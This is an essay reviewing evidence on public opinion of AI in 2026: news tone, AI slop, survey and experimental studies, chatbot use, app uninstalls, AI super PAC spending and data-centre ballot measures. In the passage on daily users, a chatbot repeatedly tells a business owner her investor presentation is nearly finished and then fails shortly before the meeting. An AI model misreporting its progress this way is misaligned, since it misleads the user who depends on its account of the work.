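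This pattern fits the Ipsos polls, in which Indians and Chinese people are much more positive about AI than Americans. But newspapers may follow their readers' views as much as they shape them, and the Chinese press works under state control, so its positive coverage is weak evidence of what Chinese journalists think. The articles also stop in September 2024, when Gallup's measure of American opinion was still becoming less negative, so they can't explain why opinion became more negative in 2026.

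More recent coverage did become more negative. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) analysed 6,006 articles from leading outlets in 45 countries for CARMA, a company that measures media coverage for public-relations clients. The share of optimistic coverage fell from 57% in 2025 to 47% in the first half of 2026, while the negative share rose by 15 points. Reporters wrote more about cybercrime, lawsuits, job losses and military AI.

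CARMA's own survey of 6,300 people in 19 countries found that trust in AI rose from 26% to 30%. If news tone drove opinion directly, trust should have fallen too. Sanchis suggests that people now judge AI more by everyday experience than by headlines. This is plausible, but the survey had only 300 or 400 people per country, and CARMA sells advice on how to talk about AI. In the United States, opinion and coverage both became more negative over roughly the same period. The news may have changed people's minds, or journalists and the public may have reacted to the same events.

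### Does AI slop sour people on AI?

AI slop, meaning low-quality, mass-produced AI-generated content, could also turn people against AI. People see it in their own feeds every day, so unlike with a news story, they don't have to believe a report about something that happened to someone else.

Li and Banks studied what people mean by "AI slop." They read 516 posts and comments containing the phrase from six Reddit communities, written between January 2023 and October 2025, and sorted them by theme. Each could fit more than one theme.

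The largest theme, with 305 posts, was defects in the content. People complained about melted faces, animal abuse, nonsensical plots and invented facts. One user described parents who had stopped taking prescribed treatments after watching AI-generated advertisements. Another 110 posts blamed the platforms, often because slop kept coming back after users had repeatedly clicked "not interested". In 103 posts, people assigned blame, warned of wider harm or described ways to fight back, such as blocking accounts or cancelling subscriptions.

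But 68 posts expressed enjoyment, sometimes mixed with guilt. Some of the six communities exist to mock AI, so the posts probably underrepresent people who like slop.

Most of the anger was aimed at the people who made the videos, the advertisers who used them, and the executives who profited, rather than at AI itself. Only 25 posts linked slop to wider harms such as lost jobs or wasted water. The clearest dislike of AI itself was in 35 posts that rejected content simply because a machine had made it. Some users wanted a human artist to redraw an AI-generated picture even though they supported its message.

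Slop may still damage AI's reputation, since people can resent AI in general without writing about it. The timing fits, because AI video tools became widely available while young adults, who use video platforms heavily, were growing more negative about AI. But they were also worrying about jobs, so the timing can't separate the effect of slop from the effect of those worries.

A platform could measure how AI slop affects opinion of AI by giving a random half of its users a filter for AI-generated images, like the tools Pinterest has introduced, and later surveying both halves about their views. No one appears to have published such an experiment.

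### People who use social media more tend to like AI more

In most surveys, heavy users of social media are more positive about AI than light users, the opposite of what we would expect if social media made people more negative. *Ingredients of “a confusing cocktail”* (2026), based on a survey of 981 American adults, reports that people who used social media more had more positive opinions of AI, as did people who followed liberal mass media. Trust in AI companies and in science was the strongest predictor of a positive opinion, while people who knew more about science were more negative.

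*Social Media Use and Attitudes toward AI* (2024) uses a two-wave survey of 5,110 Americans on algorithms, facial recognition and driverless cars. Heavier users of social media tended to see these technologies as fairer and less threatening, and so had more positive attitudes toward them. The survey predates the worst of the AI slop, and the three technologies it covered have little to do with chatbots.

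These results do not show that social media makes people like AI. In a survey of more than 1,000 adults in Germany, described by PsyPost, people with positive attitudes toward AI were more prone to problematic social media use. The researchers proposed that liking AI may draw people to platforms that use it. An interest in new technology could also lead to both. Age complicates the comparison too, since young adults use social media heavily and, until recently, worried less about AI.

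The University of South Carolina's AI Public Opinion Tracker surveyed 1,051 Americans in December 2025 and placed them on a scale from sceptical to optimistic about AI. People who followed digital news more closely were more sceptical, but which channels they used made little difference. Frequent use of AI was among the strongest predictors of optimism. Believing that AI improves productivity also predicted optimism, but that result is circular because the belief is one of the items that make up the scale. The sample also looks unusually keen on AI. A majority rated AI's effect on society as positive, which no poll with a random sample found in 2026.

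Following technology news seems to raise both hopes and fears about AI. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) found that regular readers were more likely to describe AI as social progress and also more likely to describe it as a Pandora's box. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 1,035 Americans about AI image generators, found that people who followed technology news were more supportive of AI art but also more likely to believe that the generators would take artists' jobs and steal their styles.

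*In AI We Trust* (2025) reports that the link between Americans' media habits and their trust in the people who manage AI differs between liberals and conservatives. A weak average link could therefore hide stronger links within each group that partly cancel out.

### What people think after reading about AI

Experiments avoid these problems by controlling what people see. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the common complaint that describing AI as if it were human makes people overestimate or fear it.

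The researchers edited explanatory articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", and the other that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. American participants were randomly assigned to a version and answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages. The comparison included the 718 people who passed a reading test. Another 97 read a "Doomsday" set of articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

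The human-like wording made little or no difference. Across both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures, including AI's overall impact on society, and was inconclusive on whether AI would match human teachers.

The Doomsday articles did change people's views. The researchers measured the strength of this evidence with a Bayes factor:

(probability of the results if opinions changed) / (probability of the results if they did not)

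People became more negative about AI's impact on society. The Bayes factor was about 147,000, so a change was almost certain. Confidence that testing can make AI safe also fell, with a Bayes factor of 37. For the questions about AI replacing workers, however, the results were seven times more likely if opinions had not changed than if they had. A Bayes factor measures how strong the evidence is that opinions changed, not how much they changed.

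The Doomsday result is weaker than these factors suggest, because they compare each reader's answers before and after reading rather than comparing Doomsday readers with another group. The task took about 38 minutes on average, and after several pages of warnings some people may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The articles were long and one-sided, and the participants had a reason to read them carefully. By contrast, a video about an AI failure may last 20 seconds, although people may see hundreds of them.

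Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested a more balanced message. They showed 1,198 people in the United Kingdom three short scenarios, about tax, welfare and bail decisions. For each scenario the researchers randomly chose one of five versions:

- Officials do the work.
- AI does the routine tasks, with clear benefits.
- AI brings the same benefits, but the state comes to depend on it.
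- AI brings the same benefits, but people can't effectively challenge its decisions.
- AI brings the same benefits, but nobody can see how it reaches its decisions.

Reading only about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also slightly raised people's sense of lost control, from 4.14 to 4.50. When the scenario included any one of the drawbacks, trust fell below the level for officials, and the sense of lost control rose to about 5.4. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of people who read about a drawback wanted the state to use less AI, while 45% of those who read only about officials wanted it to use more.

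One paragraph about a drawback therefore outweighed the benefits people had just read about. That resembles what happens when a widely used product becomes known for a single failure. But the scenarios were hypothetical and people answered immediately after reading them, so the results may overstate how much opinion would move in ordinary life, where people forget most of what they read and hear replies from the other side.

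### Hearsay against experience

A field experiment in early 2023 addressed the problem of immediate answers and compared hearsay with first-hand experience. Political scientists recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and 1,502 completed the final survey. The workers could be given a task that paid $1 or a better one that paid $3. Some learned that an algorithm had chosen their task, and others that a named member of staff had. Some got the task they wanted and others did not.

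In reality, everyone then rated eight comments by experts. Some workers read comments mostly about AI's benefits, others read comments mostly about its dangers, and a comparison group read comments about fashion. Four to seven days later, what appeared to be a different employer asked all of them whether governments should use algorithms for decisions such as parole and food stamps.

Dealing with the algorithm had no measurable effect on these opinions, even for people it had turned down, though workers with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied and put in less effort. Reading comments about benefits, however, made people 12 points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and reading comments about dangers made them 8 points less likely. Attitudes to using AI in parole decisions hardly changed.

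Positive comments had the larger effect overall, and they also won over people who had started out sceptical. This seems to contradict the British experiment, in which drawbacks had more influence than benefits. The reason may be that the British participants read about a specific weakness in the system they were judging, whereas the American workers read general comments about AI. Many of the workers already opposed algorithms in government, so they may have learned little from the warnings. The study also took place in early 2023, when only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT and Republicans and Democrats did not differ on the issue, so opinions may have been easier to change than they are now.

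The experiment is a poor test of using AI in daily life, since one decision about a $3 job is very different from months of asking a chatbot for help. Using a chatbot also teaches people about only some of AI's faults. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, showed 960 Americans realistic scenarios in which a fictional chatbot went wrong. Participants widely recognised failures that appear in the output, such as invented facts, but were often unaware of problems that arise earlier, such as how developers collect data. A user can catch a chatbot inventing a fact, but has to learn from other people that a company trained it on artists' work without permission. Creative theft is the largest subject among TikTok and YouTube videos that resist AI, yet many Americans still seem to know little about how companies collect training data.

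### Following the same people's feeds and opinions

The best evidence would come from a panel study that records what people see in their feeds and asks the same people for their opinion of AI several times. No published study appears to do both. Among the larger surveys, the one of 5,110 people comes closest, but it measured how much people used social media, not what they saw there. Brewer's surveys likewise rely on people's memory of their own media habits.

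*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for over a year but did not record their social media feeds. Their self-rated dependence on AI rose, while their positive attitudes fell from 3.84 to 3.65 on a five-point scale and their negative attitudes fell from 3.45 to 3.17. As they relied on AI more, they became less emotional about it rather than more hostile. The sample is too small to represent the public, but the result shows why a panel needs to measure liking and disliking separately. A question that asks people to choose between the two could miss this change.

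A study that could detect realistic effects would have to be large. Suppose half the people in one group are negative about AI, and a changed feed would raise that share by 3 points in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with one survey at the end, researchers need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.03²

people in each group, or roughly 4,400. Surveying everyone beforehand as well would reduce that number, but people also drop out of long studies. The Twitter study that compared ranked and chronological tweets had 806 participants in total.

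Researchers would also have to decide what to change in the feed. Removing all posts about AI would test whether constant exposure to the subject affects opinion, while removing only posts about AI failures would test the claim that those failures turn people against it. Platforms could run either experiment far more easily than universities can, since they already record what each person sees and routinely test changes on random groups of users.

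## Does negative opinion reduce the use of AI or change policy?

Americans have used AI more each year while their opinion of it has worsened. In a Pew survey of 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February 2026, 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). In the same survey, 40% expected AI's effect on society over the next 20 years to be negative and 16% expected it to be positive.

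Pew changed its question between those two surveys. In 2024 it asked people who had heard at least a little about chatbots whether they had ever used one. In 2026 it reported the share who "ever use" them. Someone who tried a chatbot once and gave up is more likely to be counted under the 2024 wording, so the change probably did not create the rise. Pew's question about ChatGPT alone kept the same wording for three years, and the share who had used it rose from 18% in 2023 to 23% in 2024 and 34% in 2025.

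Negative opinion may still have slowed the growth of AI use, which might have been faster if people had liked AI more. But many people both use AI and worry about it, at least 49% of Americans according to what Quinnipiac's poll results imply. Pew's age figures also suggest this overlap. Among adults under 50, 57% use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults, yet adults under 30 are the most likely to expect AI to harm society, at 48%.

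### Why people keep using it

Usefulness is the reason with the best evidence. In Pew's survey, 30% of adults said chatbots help their productivity, 5% said they hurt it and 14% said they do neither. The rest don't use chatbots. Among users alone, about six in ten feel more productive and one in ten less. Users are more divided about creativity, with 43% saying chatbots help it and 22% saying they hurt it. These are people's own impressions, and anyone who found chatbots useless has probably stopped using them and so isn't counted among users.

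As in the Ipsos and Fox News polls, people are also less pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives than on society. In Pew's survey, pessimists outnumber optimists by 24 points on society but by only 8 (31% to 23%) on their own lives. A person who fears that AI will destroy jobs can't prevent it by giving up ChatGPT, and may fall behind colleagues who keep using it. Similarly, many people who worry about the climate still drive, because stopping would inconvenience them and do almost nothing to slow warming.

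Some use involves little choice. Sixty per cent of adults read the AI summaries above search results, and another 10% weren't sure whether they did. Since only 49% use chatbots, at least 11% of adults read AI summaries without using a chatbot. Search companies show the summaries whether or not people want them, so reading them is not evidence that someone approves of AI.

Employers may also push people to use AI. Pew found that 38% of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work, but that figure doesn't separate workers whose employers require AI from those who choose to use it. In a late 2025 survey of American and British managers, about three-quarters reported moderate or high support for AI from their executives. Executives can support AI without requiring it, so it remains unclear how many people use it at work only because they must.

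### Users who forgave serious errors

Chatbots have many regular users, nearly all of whom have caught one in an error, so a single mistake is usually not enough to drive people away. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily users in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. Participants recorded short videos about three notable experiences with AI, then gave interviews of about two hours in their homes and offices. Twelve spoke to the researchers again later.

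An American business owner, whom the researchers call Rhonda, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she credited chatbots with much larger benefits, including helping her to recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult.

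A medical student called Sal got investment advice that included an invented figure, which he noticed only after a long exchange. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he told the researchers. A salesman called Teddy switched from ChatGPT to DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, when ChatGPT got stuck on a task. OpenAI lost some business, but Teddy did not use AI less.

Most participants were very sceptical about AI's effects on society, and some feared that it was dulling their own minds, but they did not plan to change their habits. Elsa, a German actor and writer, described feeling powerless and said of AI, "I can't stop it." The gap seen in the Pew survey also appears here within individuals.

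A serious weakness of the study is that the researchers recruited only people who used a chatbot every day, which excluded anyone who had stopped after a bad mistake. The study therefore shows that people can keep using chatbots after serious errors, but not how often such errors make people stop. Google also funded the work and employs several of the researchers. Still, the result is consistent with the diagram experiment, in which repeated failures only slightly lowered what people would pay to use an AI tool.

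### Too little trust, and trust that fits the tool

Beacock and colleagues argue that trust is the wrong explanation for daily use. Their participants didn't ask whether a chatbot deserved trust. They weighed what they stood to gain against what a mistake would cost, and the calculation can be made exact. Let p be the chance that the answer is right, G the gain from a right answer and L the loss from a wrong one. Using the tool pays on average when

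p × G > (1 − p) × L

which is the same as p > L / (G + L). Suppose a chatbot saves ten minutes on an email, and a bad draft wastes five. The threshold is 5/15, so a chatbot that is right a third of the time is just good enough. If it saves an hour on a legal brief, but an invented court case would cost 100 hours of trouble, it must be right more than 99% of the time.

A lawyer who believes a chatbot is right 90% of the time should use it for emails but not for briefs. If that figure is correct, the lawyer is right to avoid it for briefs, and persuading them to trust AI more would do harm. If the chatbot is in fact right 99.9% of the time on briefs, the lawyer trusts it too little and loses the benefit of using it. A fall in trust found by a survey could reflect either case, because the survey measures how much people trust AI, not how reliable AI is at the tasks they have in mind.

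The interviews also include people who trusted AI too much. Lila kept revising work emails with ChatGPT because she assumed that anything it produced was better than her own writing. Sal professed distrust but still did not check the invented figure. People need to find out when a tool was wrong to match their trust to its reliability, and a German lawyer in the study said that chatbots present wrong results so believably that she had trouble spotting them.

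### A two-minute video about job losses

Managers decide which tools a team adopts, so bad news that sways a manager could slow AI adoption more than bad news that sways one user. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, tested this in November 2025 on about 2,000 managers, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. Each manager watched one of three videos of about two minutes, chosen at random. One summarised research showing that AI makes workers more productive, another summarised research on AI replacing workers, and the third listed neutral facts about AI companies.

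The managers then rated, on five-point scales, how likely they were to adopt new AI, expand it, slow it or halt it, and whether they would argue for more of it in their organisation. Those who had watched the job-loss video scored 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations lower than those who had watched the neutral one. About two in three of them scored below the neutral group's average, compared with the one in two expected if the video had no effect.

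The productivity video made no measurable difference on average, though it raised support for AI by about 0.2 standard deviations among managers whose teams rarely used AI. Over 70% of the managers already felt positive about AI, and many had probably heard the video's claims before. But only 13% of the whole sample had expected AI mainly to replace workers, so the job-loss video was unwelcome news to most of them.

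After the job-loss video, the managers also planned to employ fewer people, by about 0.2 standard deviations, and were no more willing to argue for hiring or against layoffs. These answers don't fit the idea that they wanted to protect their staff. Merritt and colleagues suggest that the managers reacted by holding on to what they had. The fall in planned staffing came mostly from the American managers and was smaller and less certain among the British.

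This experiment measured managers' plans minutes after a video and did not check whether any team used less AI a month later. The scale is also relative, so a manager can drop well below the average and still intend to use plenty of AI. Before the videos, fewer than 3% expected their team's use to shrink. Merritt and colleagues suggest that news about job losses may be affecting adoption in the wider economy, which is plausible but remains a prediction.

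### What happens when a company admits using AI

Newspapers that use AI have to decide whether to tell their readers. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust*, gave 40 people news articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written from real stories. Some articles had no notice, some had a one-line notice that an AI tool was used, and some had a detailed notice. The detailed version listed the stages at which AI had helped, confirmed that a human had reviewed the text and gave an address for reporting errors.

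Readers trusted articles less when they carried a detailed notice about the use of AI, and fewer wanted to subscribe to the fictional outlet that published them. A one-line notice made little difference to either, though with 40 participants the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. AI was used on every article, including those without a notice, so the drop came from the notice and not from worse writing. The detailed notice's list of stages may have made AI's role seem larger, or its address for reporting errors may have made readers think of errors. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

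About two-thirds of participants nevertheless preferred the detailed notice. Publishers therefore have a commercial reason to withhold what most readers say they want.

Readers' lower trust may be reasonable. Prajod and colleagues told participants that they had a limited number of tokens, each of which would reveal one article's source. Readers spent more tokens when they saw a notice about AI use, and most when the notice was detailed. Checking the source is a sensible response to learning that a machine wrote the text.

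In one of the earlier experiments that Prajod and colleagues review, the label "AI-generated" made people rate headlines as less accurate whether the headlines were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them. The loss of trust therefore did not depend on the headlines' reliability. These readers seem to have assumed that no human had supervised the work. In another experiment, listing the sources behind an AI-written article reduced the loss of trust.

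Axios' *The AI perception bubble* cites a Gartner survey in which half of American consumers preferred brands that don't use generative AI in their advertising and other public content. Eighty percent of public-relations professionals said they already used it. The Gartner survey measured stated preferences, and shoppers who dislike an AI-made advertisement may still buy the product if it is cheaper.

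### Deleting the app

On TikTok, young people have posted videos asking viewers to choose between AI and animals. Prolific North's *My daughter deleted AI*, a column by a parent in the north of England, reports that a 13-year-old and all her friends had removed AI apps from their phones. One friend called everything AI makes "slop" and complained that people were ruining the planet to make silly videos.

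The column reports more than 27 million posts. That is TikTok's count for the audio clip, so it probably includes videos that used the same music for other choices, and a person can post such a video without deleting anything. Many of the videos were made with AI tools. The columnist expected many of the teenagers to return within the week. The column describes one group of friends well, but nobody seems to have counted how many young people stay away.

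Companies that track phone apps recorded a burst of ChatGPT deletions in early 2026. A campaign called QuitGPT had been urging people since early February to cancel ChatGPT, and then OpenAI made a deal with the US Department of War. American users removed the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on Saturday 28 February as on the day before (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*).

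Many of those users probably kept using AI. Claude, whose maker Anthropic had refused to work with the department, rose to the top of Apple's US App Store the same weekend. *QuitGPT is going viral*, in Tom's Guide, describes a campaign that asked people to move to other chatbots. The boycott targeted one company's conduct and may have had almost no effect on total AI use.

The burst of uninstalls also faded. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) reports that uninstalls were about five times the previous year's level in March and a little over twice that level in April. Some of that increase is to be expected because far more people had the app to delete. The boycott also can't explain why OpenAI missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, because that was two months before the deal.

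### Campaign money

American companies can try to influence elections through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. In 2026, two super PAC networks fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future, whose biggest donors include Marc Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) describes Leading the Future's aims more bluntly, as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

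Published totals for this spending differ because journalists counted different things.

| Source | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* | AI super PACs on both sides, 68 House and Senate seats, whole campaign | $79 million |
| Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* | Both networks, primaries only | $50.7 million |
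| Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* | Pro-AI groups only, direct spending on candidates up to late October | Over $29 million |

More than 40% of the primary money went to one contest, the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who helped write New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reports that Lasher promised in his victory speech not to take his cues from either company. Both leading candidates wanted regulation, so the race is a poor test of whether voters want it.

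The industry then spent much less on close contests. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Observers Sledge interviewed thought the companies had realised how unpopular AI had become. Some of their advertisements also avoided the subject. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one for a Republican candidate that praised a "MAGA warrior" without explicitly mentioning AI, although a branch of Leading the Future had paid for it.

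An AI network could back candidates in safe seats even if the public liked AI. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC backs many candidates who are almost certain to win, which rewards its allies and makes it look powerful. In 2026 its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future may also have chosen likely winners, which could explain why 25 of the 28 candidates it backed had won their primaries, as CNBC reported.

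### What the November elections changed

Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general election. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican candidate, Darline Graham, who lost. Her Democratic opponent had called her "Data Center Darline". In October, before the vote, OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

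Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, writes that anger over data centres helped them. It may have, but the president's party nearly always loses House seats in a midterm election. Stan also reports that most Republicans backed by either network lost in the closest races. If voters had been punishing candidates friendly to the AI industry, the Republicans whom Public First supported should have done better than the others. Researchers could measure the effect of data centres by comparing the swing to the Democrats in districts where a company plans to build one with the swing in similar districts where none is planned.

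The effect of opinion on local rules is much easier to see, because in many places voters made the rules themselves. Stan counts 41 ballot measures on data centres, 40 of which went against the data centres. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reports such votes in ten states. These votes are binding, unlike poll responses. However, they are not a representative sample, since people organise ballots where many of their neighbours already object, and they concern buildings, not what AI companies may do with their models.

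Most of the state-level response so far consists of promises. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the incoming Democratic governor of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a halt to new data centres until the legislature could restrict them. The state's new US senator, James Talarico, wants to end a sales-tax exemption for data centres that could cost Texas $3.3 billion, but only the state can repeal it. The legislature has yet to act on either proposal.

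National law is further away. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to pause the development of more advanced AI, Reason magazine reported in November, but it has not become law. A Democratic Congress may be more willing to pass restrictions. Newsweek scored every member on a scale from one (sceptic) to five (booster), and on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, Rouhandeh reports. But the Trump administration has built its economic programme around AI, and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

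The industry may also have helped its opponents. Its groups spent so much that they made AI a more visible issue for voters, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

### Paying for a better reputation

Companies have responded to local opposition to data centres with public relations, some of it under other names. *Big Tech's PR Playbook for Overcoming Data Center Opponents* (Jackson and Totoni, 2026) describes Virginia Connects, a non-profit that spent about $700,000 in the 2024 fiscal year on mailers, text messages and other outreach in favour of data centres. Its principal officer also runs the Data Center Coalition, an industry lobby group. Groups with matching names and similar websites have since appeared in Texas, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Indiana, Georgia and Oregon. The coalition says these groups exist to educate communities about the benefits of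 data centres.

Build American AI, a group associated with Leading the Future, recruited social media influencers to promote data centres as part of a race with China. It also spent more than half a million dollars on advertisements that collected the contact details of between 500,000 and a million supporters, very roughly a dollar or less per name. The group can use such a list to claim a large following, but people who filled in a form may never do anything else.

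Jackson and Totoni think it is unclear whether these campaigns have persuaded anyone. One Virginia group's TikTok page has dozens of videos but little engagement. OpenAI's luxury retreat for influencers in the Hudson Valley went worse, and Axios reports that critics attacked the creators who attended. Support for data centres fell in national polls during much of this spending, but it might have fallen further without the campaigns. No published experiment has tested the advertisements.

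Persuading the public may matter less than persuading a few officials. In Henry County, Indiana, a commissioner said that most residents supported a proposed data centre. More than 80% of the messages he had received urged him to vote against it, according to records obtained by its opponents. He and a colleague approved the rezoning by two votes to one. Voters in Festus, Missouri, removed four council members who had supported a data centre, but the city went ahead with the project.
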